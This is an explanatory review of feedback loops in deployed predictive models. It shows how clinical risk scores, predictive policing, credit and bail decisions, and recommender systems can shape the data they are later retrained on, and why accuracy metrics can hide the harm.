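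The change in AUC is therefore informative only to someone who knows the other two facts and whose hospital meets the conditions. Otherwise, a rise is consistent with either harm or benefit. The AUC on historical data doesn't show which will occur, because the conditions for harm don't depend on it. A model can pass validation at several other hospitals and still lead to worse treatment.

A model's AUC can fall because treatment guided by its predictions worked. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.66. The clinic then gives the high-risk group a drug that cuts their risk to 10%, so both groups have the same risk and the AUC falls to 0.5. If the clinic monitored only the AUC, it would switch off a model that had helped prevent two thirds of the heart attacks in the high-risk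 group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues point out that checking only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the model rated most of them as low-risk.

How often harmful cases arise in practice is unknown. Van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the size of the effects in a numerical experiment and found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped both groups about equally, so the result doesn't depend on extreme assumptions. But real doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before a model was introduced, and real models use many features. The paper leaves both complications to later work. It does describe a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome, because they assume treatment would be futile. The theorem can't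 be used to determine whether these scores have harmed anyone.

### Why good calibration before and after means that nothing changed

Checking calibration looks like a better safeguard. In the radiotherapy example, it would show that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive after deployment, although the model predicts 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, each group's survival rate is the same before and after. A calibrated model's forecast for each group equals that group's actual survival rate, so the same forecast must match both the old rate and the new one. Either doctors didn't change how they treated the group, or the change made no difference to survival. If the model had helped patients, more of them would have survived than it predicted, and it would not have been calibrated after deployment.

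A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions, so the paper's conclusion that it is useless goes slightly too far. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If a centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients who gain nothing from it, their survival stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but they avoid the side effects.

The theorem also assumes that nobody retrains the model. If the cancer centre retrains it on the new records, it will predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. With a cut-off at 50%, the decisions stay the same, so the retrained model is stable in the sense used earlier. It is perfectly calibrated on its own data, and compared with the original model, its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and its squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20. It is better by every usual measure, but patients with fast-growing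 tumours still go without a treatment that would help them.

A hospital needs to compare patients' outcomes, not the model's scores. Comparing survival before and after deployment is a start, but other things may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen care providers and not to others.

### When the prediction becomes the label

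The cancer centre retrained once and got a stable model. With other updating rules, each new model can be worse than the last. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death.

The researchers imagine a model that predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the clinician believes it, the patient gets painkillers instead of treatment and dies. The simulation represents this by changing the label from "survived" to "died" with a fixed probability, which the paper calls trust. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient still dies, so only false alarms can change a label. The program then updates the model on the altered labels and moves its cut-off so that it again flags 20% of the recorded survivors.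 They measure the true false-positive rate on separate records that the model has never influenced.

A simplified calculation shows why the true rate climbs. Keep the model's ranking of patients fixed and set the cut-off using only the newest batch. Let $F$ be the share of true survivors whom the model flags, and let $\gamma$ be the level of trust. A share $\gamma F$ of the survivors now count as deaths. The new cut-off flags 20% of the remaining recorded survivors, as well as those whose labels changed, so the next false-positive rate is

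$$F' = \gamma F + 0.2\,(1-\gamma F) = 0.2 + 0.8\,\gamma F.$$

Starting from a rate of 20%, this gives:

| Trust | False deaths in the first 1,000 records | True rate after 1 update | After 5 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| 70% | 126 | 31% | 44% | 45% |
| 90% | 162 | 34% | 61% | 71% |
| 100% | 180 | 36% | 74% | 100% |

If clinicians fully trust the model, it eventually flags every patient. At 50% trust, the share of patients flagged levels off at a third, because clinicians keep recording survivors among those the model predicted would die. As in the earlier example of users who copy a model's predictions, the people who ignore the model limit the damage.

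The full simulation showed the same pattern. Adam and colleagues tried trust levels from 50% to 100% and found that scepticism slowed the rise considerably, whereas with complete trust the rate kept growing with each update. How often the clinicians raised false alarms themselves made little difference, but the amount of clean data mattered a great deal. In one test with full trust, a fixed cut-off and an initial rate of 20%, a model trained on only 100 records had reached 46% after 30 new records, while a model trained on 1,000 was still at 19% after 20 new records.

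The researchers also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false alarms increased. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest. The random forest's cut-off rose over time, so it made fewer false alarms on the old, clean records that the simulation used to set trust. Clinicians' trust therefore rose while the model got worse on new patients.

AUC was again an unreliable measure of performance. With a simple linear model, it stayed stable while false alarms multiplied, because the ranking of patients hardly changed and only the cut-off moved. With random forests, AUC fell. A model updated every year performed better than one not updated since 1997 when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

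Under full trust, recorded deaths in the first batch rise from 10% to 28%, so the labels become more varied overall and their entropy increases from 0.47 to 0.86 bits. But every patient the model flagged now has the label "died", so the labels within that group don't vary and the model appears never to raise a false alarm. The whole dataset would approach a single label only if the updates continued until most patients were labeled "died".

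### Updating a model that has already been in use

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied how design choices affect this process. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. The model then gradually learns to predict its own outputs, while its score on the recorded labels stays level or improves. Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which staff don't see the model's predictions, but this can't reveal the problem because nobody acts on the predictions.

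When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple linear model because they had enough capacity to memorise the false labels. Standard methods that limit overfitting slowed the decline. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the engineers kept all the old data, but much more if they discarded it, because they then lost the clean records from before deployment. A model with a 20% false-positive rate whose errors clinicians ignored half the time deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors they always accepted, although both began with about the same number of false labels. This is because random corrections reach some of the model's confident mistakes, while a stricter cut-off removes only borderline ones.

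The researchers tried three methods for spotting suspicious records afterwards, but on a dataset of credit risks, none did better than chance at finding the labels that the model had corrupted. These labels match the model's own predictions, so they don't look like mistakes. On the hospital data, leaving out every new patient the model had flagged was the crudest remedy and the most effective.

The predictions discussed so far cause the outcome they forecast, but many hospital models are meant to prevent it. Retraining then makes the next model too optimistic, as in the earlier readmission example. Other models can be affected too. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a summary of a study at Mount Sinai in New York, gives the example of a model that helps to prevent sepsis. Because sepsis can lead to death, a hospital that later builds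 a model to predict death will also be training it on altered outcomes.

St Michael's Hospital in Toronto has tried to measure this effect in CHARTwatch, a system it introduced in 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. Of the scenarios the researchers simulated, the one that most closely matched their observations had alerts preventing the bad outcome in about one in ten patients who would otherwise have had it. They estimated that each retraining under these conditions would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up.

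This result is far milder than those of the simulations with full trust, and it is a more useful guide to an ordinary warning system, though it comes from one hospital and the retraining was simulated. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the retraining data may help, since the alert might have saved them. But some of those patients would have been fine without it. After the removal, every remaining patient with an alert had a bad outcome, so the next model has no false alarms to learn from.

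## Policing and lending, where decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

A model used to decide where officers patrol or who gets a loan also determines which outcomes the next model can learn from. The data can therefore lose variety even if the world outside stays the same, whereas in the hospital examples, acting on a forecast changed what happened to patients.

### Two districts and an urn

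*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the policing problem with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded crime in the first district and a black ball for each recorded crime in the second. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of black balls is therefore both the department's estimate of the second district's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes there next.

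If a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either district, the urn's final share of black balls is random rather than always half. It follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With ten of each, the second district's final share has a 95% chance of falling between 29% and 71%.

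Larger starting counts make the result less random but not more accurate. If the urn starts with 900 red balls and 100 black ones because the department used to patrol the first district nine times as often, the split stays close to 90–10. About nine in ten new records then come from the first district only because about nine in ten patrols go there, yet the records seem to confirm the old pattern.

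Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% of the time in the second, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. A split in proportion to crime would give it only 52.4%. If patrols start out evenly divided, the second district gains 11 balls for every 10 in the first. When it has 60% of the patrols, it gains 16.5 for every 10. Its share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the existing ones, so its share of the patrols keeps rising towards 100%.

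In the limit, every new record comes from the second district. The entropy of the district label has fallen from about 1 bit to 0, and a model that predicts the district of the next recorded crime is always right. Crime in the first district is as common as before, but it isn't recorded because no officers are there to discover it.

The theorem doesn't give a speed, and in this example the process is slow. If we ignore chance, going from 50 balls of each colour to a 60–40 split takes about 7,100 discovered crimes, or more than 180 years of daily patrols. A wider gap between the districts speeds it up, and so does discarding old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and a 1% chance of each ball disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the busier district.

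### What residents' reports change

Real departments also hear about crime from residents, including crime in places where nobody patrols. In the urn, each report adds a ball for the district it came from, regardless of where the officer went that day. The table applies the formula from Ensign and colleagues to the 10% and 11% example.

| Weight on residents' reports | Second district's final share of patrols |
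|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Giving reports even a modest weight removes most of the error here, though, as Ensign and colleagues stress, reports can't remove all of it. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more. With the Oakland rates and equal weights, the busier district would get 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

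This relies on residents reporting crime at its true rate in both districts. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a 2019 federal report in which only 41% of victims of violent crime reported it to the police. Policing can also affect reporting. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) describes a study which estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. If people in one district stop calling, unreported crime there looks the same in the data as no crime.

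### Filtering the records

Ensign and colleagues propose to correct the loop by leaving some discovered crimes out of the data. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours.

Suppose 90% of the balls are red, so the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in the first district and 100 in the second. At crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer discovers 90 crimes in the first district and 11 in the second. The second draw keeps a tenth of the first district's records and nine tenths of the second's, which leaves 9 and 9.9, the same 10 to 11 ratio as the crime rates. Survey statisticians get the same result by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled.

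A department could apply this filter without knowing how its software works, because the filter only changes what goes in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the best-known American vendors. The simulated patrol shares fluctuated around the correct level with the filter, but without it they fluctuated wildly between runs and didn't settle at that level.

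The filter is wasteful, since it discards 82 of the 101 records in this example. It also needs some patrols in every district. It corrects only for where officers go, so it wouldn't help if officers looked harder for crime in places the software had flagged.

### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated that last possibility. PredPol's algorithm divides a city into small squares and predicts a crime rate for each one:

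$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the square's long-run background rate. Each crime recorded there at an earlier time $t_i$ raises the prediction by $\theta\omega$, and this increase fades at a rate set by $\omega$. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It has no term for the number of officers present to record a crime.

Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use, which they made by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. When they ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that these records already over-represented.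 If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

That first run contained no feedback. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the other squares, rose above its level in the first run. The algorithm and the police records were real, but the 20% increase was assumed, so the run shows that extra discoveries would concentrate the forecasts without showing that officers make extra discoveries where they are sent.

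PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it didn't predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating Oakland as typical of how PredPol is used. But PredPol also concedes the main point, that the choice of crimes determines whether a feedback loop is a concern.

### The Los Angeles trial

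In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the algorithm on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The researchers randomly assigned each day to the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which had chosen the boxes. In this trial and a similar one in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts.

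In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler returned to the Los Angeles data to look at arrests. Brantingham and Mohler disclose in the paper that they co-founded PredPol.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per reported crime, analyst's map | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
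| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but reported crime there rose about as much or more, because the algorithm chose busier places. Arrests across each division stayed about the same. Any differences in the racial mix of arrests, either inside the boxes or across the divisions, could be due to chance.

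Isaac, who had worked on the Oakland study, disputes the conclusion. He points out that arrests of Black people in the Southwest boxes rose by 122%, and he calculates that the increase in Black arrest rates across the three divisions was statistically significant. But he seems to have applied tests meant for counts to rates per 100,000 residents, which can make a few arrests look like many. In Foothill the counts were only 2 and 9. His stronger objection is that most arrests were unrelated to the crimes the algorithm was predicting. In Foothill, 41% were for offences such as loitering and drug possession, which leave officers a lot of discretion.

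Neither analysis tests the runaway loop. The algorithm learned from reported crimes, so extra arrests for loitering didn't affect its next forecast. The two kinds of map also alternated from day to day within the same divisions and shared the same crime history. If records had slowly become more concentrated, the effect would have appeared in both maps and largely cancelled out of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism would be more justified if a department used arrests or discretionary offences as inputs.

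### Patrols that reduce the records

The closest field test of the loop is Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), a study of an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added home and business burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes shown to officers before the change with similar boxes that were calculated after it but never shown.

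Sending a box to officers cut serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, with no sign that the crime had moved to neighboring areas. For these crimes, the feedback loop is reversed. A high forecast brings patrols, the patrols prevent some of the predicted crimes, and the drop in recorded crime lowers the next forecast.

There is weak evidence that traffic incidents, which usually enter the records only when an officer stops someone, increased. Calls about gunshots clearly increased, by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because officers heard shots or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The algorithm used those calls as inputs, so part of a self-reinforcing loop operated in a real city. However, the fall in serious crime was about six times as large as the increase in gunshot calls, so the patrols prevented more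 input records than they added.

The boxes also moved. Over about nine months, nearly half of the 1,924 places that the original settings selected at least once were boxes for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% were boxes for more than 100. This pattern does not match the urn model near its limit, although boxes could move from block to block and stay in the same neighbourhood. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so she estimated the effect of assigning them a box, whether or not they patrolled it.

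### Software that nobody followed

In some places the loop probably never started. The Markup analysed 23,631 predictions that PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, had made in 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. A reported crime of the right type, time and place matched 0.6% of the predictions of robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1% of those of burglary. Even a good forecaster would have low rates, because serious crime is rare in any one box on any one shift, but The Markup judged the software only slightly better than choosing locations at random.

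Plainfield's officers had entered a predicted box during its shift only 129 times, and officials insisted that even those visits were coincidences. The audit therefore measures the forecasts with almost no feedback from policing, and does not show what would have happened if officers had followed them. In 11 departments that shared arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

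Police departments that gave up such systems mostly did so for reasons other than a proven feedback loop. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that an internal audit in Los Angeles found too little data to judge PredPol. According to Government Technology, the city's police also ended LASER, a separate programme that identified hot spots of gun and gang violence, and called its data inconsistent. Elgin, Illinois, stopped using PredPol's software after its police chief wrote that officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026) adds that a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

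| Step in the runaway loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Police records over-represent some places | Oakland's drug arrests, compared with survey estimates |
| Forecasts direct patrols | Logged patrol time in Los Angeles; hardly at all in Plainfield |
| Patrols add records | Gunshot calls and perhaps traffic incidents; the opposite for serious crime |
| Added records raise the next forecast | Follows from the published formula; simulated for Oakland |
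| Patrols and records concentrate round after round | Urn theorems and simulations only |

None of the field studies found that a deployed system's records became less varied over time while its measured accuracy improved.

### A refusal that no record can contradict

Police can learn about crimes that patrols miss when residents report them, but a lender cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only when an earlier decision allows them to be observed. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, but only people whose loans are approved can repay or default. Ensign and colleagues note that employers likewise see how people perform only if they hire them.

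Suppose a lender receives 500 applications a year from an established group, whose members default 5% of the time, and 100 from a newer group, whose members default 10% of the time. Loans make money as long as fewer than 12% of borrowers default, so both groups are worth lending to. In the first year a factory closes, and 20 of the 100 borrowers in the newer group default. The lender fits a model to these records. The model estimates the newer group's default risk at 20%, so the lender refuses all applicants from that group from then on.

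| | Year of the closure | Later years, group refused | Later years, if group approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| Defaults | 45 | 25 | 35 |
| Measured default rate | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Squared error of the best forecast | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| Entropy of the default label (bits) | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

After the refusal, the default rate falls by a third, the forecasts become more accurate, and the labels become less varied. Every year 90 people who would have repaid go without a loan, but the records contain nothing about them. However often the lender retrains its model, its only evidence on the group is still 20 defaults in 100 loans.

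If the first year had been unusually good, with 4 defaults, the lender would have kept lending and soon learned the true rate. Only an overly pessimistic estimate lasts, as with the coma patients whose treatment doctors withdrew. The last column also shows that a manager who judged the model by its default rate or its forecasting error would prefer to refuse the group even after learning its true default rate, because its members default more often and are harder to predict. The manager would prefer to approve them only if the model were judged by profit or by how many good borrowers the lender turns away.

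The effect on accuracy also appears in real lending data. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models*, used records from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could hide some outcomes from a model and then check its predictions against them. At the lender's own cut-off, a model trained only on applicants who would have passed was nearly as accurate as one trained on everybody. But models trained only on the safest applicants were less accurate for applicants in general, and testing them on similarly safe applicants, as a bank would, greatly overstated their accuracy.

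### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Credit analysts try to fill the gap with methods called "reject inference". The simplest method trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have defaulted, and adds these predictions to the data as if they were observed outcomes. In the example, the model predicts 20 defaults among the next 100 refused applicants. The file now contains 40 defaults in 200 loans, so the estimated default rate is still 20% but appears to have twice as much evidence behind it.

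Another method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. If the lender approved only a tenth of applicants with a certain credit score, each approved applicant counts ten times. This works if the lender chose that tenth using only information in the file. If a loan officer picked them after a reassuring interview, they are probably safer than the rest, and the weighting makes the refused applicants look safer than they are. The method also fails when a lender refuses a whole group, because the group has no accepted applicants to weight.

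In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) argued that lenders can't reliably infer how refused applicants would have repaid from their features alone, without extra assumptions or information. A lender can sometimes buy such information from a credit bureau, which has records of how applicants repaid loans from other companies. These records cover only people whom another lender accepted, so this approach fails where most lenders use similar rules.

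### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can also learn some of the missing outcomes by lending to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it picks them by lottery, they represent the other refused applicants, and the lender doesn't need to assume anything about loan officers' reasons.

In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman describe an experiment of this kind that they ran with a South African company that lent at an annual rate of about 200%. They randomly selected some applicants whom the company had narrowly refused and encouraged its loan officers to approve them. The borrowers were better off on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the loans made a profit. The company had therefore probably set its cut-off too high, and it couldn't have learned this from its ordinary records. The experiment gives no information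 about applicants far below the cut-off.

A small lottery may correct a mistake very slowly. Suppose the lender in the example approves 10 of the newer group's 100 applicants each year. If it pools the new loans with the old ones, the group's recorded default rate falls to the break-even rate of 12% only after 400 new loans, which takes 40 years. Discarding the year of the factory closure would help, but after five years the lender would have only 50 loans. An estimate from so few is typically off by about four percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 12%.

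### Bail decisions

Bail decisions leave the same gap in the records. A defendant who stays in jail until trial can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so no outcome shows whether release would have been safe. Releasing people by lottery would be hard to defend, but courts often assign cases more or less at random to judges who differ in how many people they release.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency between judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, 14 of whom miss court. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and removes the riskiest 10. If 6 of those 10 missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the stricter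 judge's 80. The comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because the algorithm only removes people whose outcomes are already on record.

This method can't test the opposite change, releasing people whom even lenient judges detain, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about these defendants for some of their wider estimates. One of their policy simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That figure describes a possible improvement in decisions and isn't evidence that retraining on bail records has caused a collapse.

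### Letting some suspect payments through

In payment fraud, a single mistake usually costs little, so random approval is easier. A company that blocks a payment never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. If it trains the next model only on payments that went through, the data contain hardly any examples of the most obvious fraud, because the old model blocked it. The new model may then let that fraud through.

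Stripe, an online payments company, has described letting through a small random share of the payments its model would normally block. Suppose the model would block 1,000 payments and the company lets 5% of them through. If 30 of these 50 turn out to be fraudulent, each represents 20 payments, so the company can estimate that about 600 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and about 400 were legitimate. It can also give each of the 50 payments a weight of 20 when it trains a new model or compares one with the old model, so that the comparison covers all payments instead of only those the old model would have allowed.

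The share needn't be the same for every payment. Stripe's method gives more suspicious payments a lower chance of approval, which limits losses. But a payment that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of approval counts as 1,000 payments in the estimate, so one or two such payments can change the result substantially. If the chance is zero for some payments, weighting can't recover their outcomes.

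## Recommendation systems that narrow tastes or lose their hardest users

A platform sees how people respond to the items it recommends but learns much less about how they would have responded to the rest. Its users can become easier to predict in three ways. They may see a narrower range of items, so their clicks vary less even though their tastes stay the same. Repeated exposure may change their interests. Or the people the platform serves badly may leave, and those who remain are easier to serve. Offering a wider choice would quickly reverse the first change, but it might not restore an interest that has faded, and it would do nothing for people who have already left.

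### Narrower choices with unchanged tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item they hadn't chosen before. The choice depended on how much they expected to enjoy an item and where it appeared in their list. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

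The simulation compared four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to each user's past choices, and one used the choices of each user's friends. The fourth, matrix factorization, inferred a few hidden dimensions of taste from all users' choices. Chaney and colleagues also included random recommendations and an ideal recommender that knew each user's true tastes.

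They measured similarity between two users as the number of items both had chosen, divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and five of those items are the same, their similarity is 5/15, or a third. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers looked for similarity above the level that the ideal recommender produced.

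A recommender trained only once made similar users slightly too alike at first, but their similarity then returned to the ideal level. Retraining it at every step on all the choices so far made the excess similarity keep growing, without making users enjoy their choices more. This happened with all four common recommenders tested, but not with random recommendations. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

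Chaney and colleagues didn't report whether the recommenders' errors fell, but they warn that testing on records produced under one recommender favours others that resemble it, so a good score may partly reflect the old rankings. In a preliminary test, reweighting the recorded choices to correct for the recommender's influence made users less alike and increased their enjoyment.

### Interests that grow with exposure

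In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) also let tastes change. They use "filter bubble" to mean that a system selects limited content, and "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest.

In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the probability of a click is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. An interest of 0 therefore means a 50% chance of a click. Each click raises the interest by a small amount $\delta$, and each time the user ignores the item, the interest falls by $\delta$. The average change per showing is

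$$\delta p - \delta(1-p) = \delta\,(2p-1).$$

If $\delta$ is positive, interest tends to rise when a click is more likely than not and to fall otherwise. The table shows how interest in two items changes from starting values of 1 and −1 when $\delta=0.01$, ignoring chance fluctuations.

| Times shown | Chance of a click, liked item | Chance of a click, disliked item | Entropy of each click (bits) |
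|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 91% | 9% | 0.44 |
| 400 | 98% | 2% | 0.12 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that interest is certain to go to one extreme or the other under three conditions. Each change must be limited in size. On average, interest must rise by at least some fixed amount per showing once it is high enough, and fall by at least some fixed amount per showing once it is low enough. If high interest merely has some chance of rising and low interest some chance of falling, interest will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started, but it may come back.

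The result depends on how people respond to exposure. In a simpler version, each exposure multiplies the distance between a user's interest and a resting level by $1+k$. With $k=0.1$ the distance grows by 10% each time, while with $k=-0.1$ it shrinks by 10% and interest returns toward the resting level, as it might for someone who tires of a song. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations so that their opinions return to where they were.

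Jiang and colleagues then compared five algorithms. Each algorithm showed a simulated user five items from a catalogue of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. They measured how quickly the user's interests moved away from their starting values, and later repeated the test with a growing catalogue.

| Algorithm, fastest first | Which items it shows | Does a growing catalogue stop the drift? |
|---|---|---|
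| Optimal oracle | Those whose appeal grows most with each click | No |
| Oracle | Those the user likes most now | No |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates when it draws a plausible rate for each item at random | Only if new items arrive at a steady rate |
| Upper confidence bound | Those with the highest click rates after a bonus for rarely shown items, with new items first | Almost entirely, even if arrivals slow down |
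| Random | Any | Yes, even if arrivals slow down |

Under every algorithm except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. This happened fastest under the two oracles because they had access to the user's interests, or to how those interests would change, and didn't need to experiment. But experimenting can also speed up the drift. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the ordinary oracle, it found items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it recommended at first. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. A growing catalogue helps because an interest can't become extreme if the system shows the item only a limited number of times.

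Jiang and colleagues state that every interest in their simulation must run to an extreme, but this can't be right for about half of the items. They drew $\delta$ at random from −0.01 to 0.01, and when it is negative, a click lowers interest. A user who likes such an item clicks on it and then likes it less, so the interest keeps returning towards the middle. Their comparison shows how quickly different algorithms exploit a tendency towards extremes, but they built that tendency into the simulated user rather than measuring it in people.

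### When badly served people leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens when errors drive people away. If a group has $\lambda$ users and an average error of $R$, the expected number in the next round is

$$\lambda' = \lambda\,\nu(R) + b,$$

where $\nu(R)$ is the share who stay, which falls as the error rises, and $b$ is the number of newcomers.

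A hypothetical news site offers everyone the same mix of stories, on a scale from −1 (all sport) to +1 (all politics). Sport readers want −1 and politics readers want +1. Each group's error, $R$, is the squared distance between the mix and what the group wants, and a share $e^{-R}$ of the group stays each round. These positions and this retention rule come from one of the paper's examples. The site starts with 3,000 sport readers and 1,500 politics readers, and 1,000 new readers of each kind join every round. It sets its mix to the average of what its current readers want, which minimizes their average error.

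| Round | Sport readers | Politics readers | Mix | Error, sport readers | Error, politics readers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,500 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2,924 | 1,254 | −0.40 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 3,704 | 1,117 | −0.54 | 0.21 | 2.36 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5,439 | 1,072 | −0.67 | 0.11 | 2.79 | 0.55 |

In every round the site offers the best single mix for its current readers, so it hasn't become better at choosing. The whole fall in average error comes from the change in readership. Politics readers have gone from a third of the audience to a sixth, and the entropy of the reader's type has dropped from 0.92 to 0.65 bits. The error for politics readers has risen by more than half.

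Hashimoto and colleagues prove that even an equal split between the groups is unstable in this example, because any chance difference between them grows, at first by about 10% a round. Once nearly all readers want sport, the site's records support offering almost nothing else. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

### Minimizing the worst error

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimizing the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error. On the news site, that means an even mix of sport and politics, which gives everyone an error of 1. Both groups then settle at about 1,580 readers.

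With the remedy, the average error by round ten would be 1.00 instead of 0.55, and the site would have about 3,160 readers instead of 6,510. A manager who judged the site by either number would reject the remedy. A site that could offer each reader a different mix would avoid much of this conflict, but it would first have to learn what each reader wants.

Many services don't know which group a user belongs to, or even what the groups are. The method therefore considers every way of giving some users more weight and others less, within a limit set by the smallest group that the owner wants to protect, and minimizes the error under the least favourable weighting. In practice, the owner can choose a threshold $\eta$ and train the model to minimize

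$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big].$$
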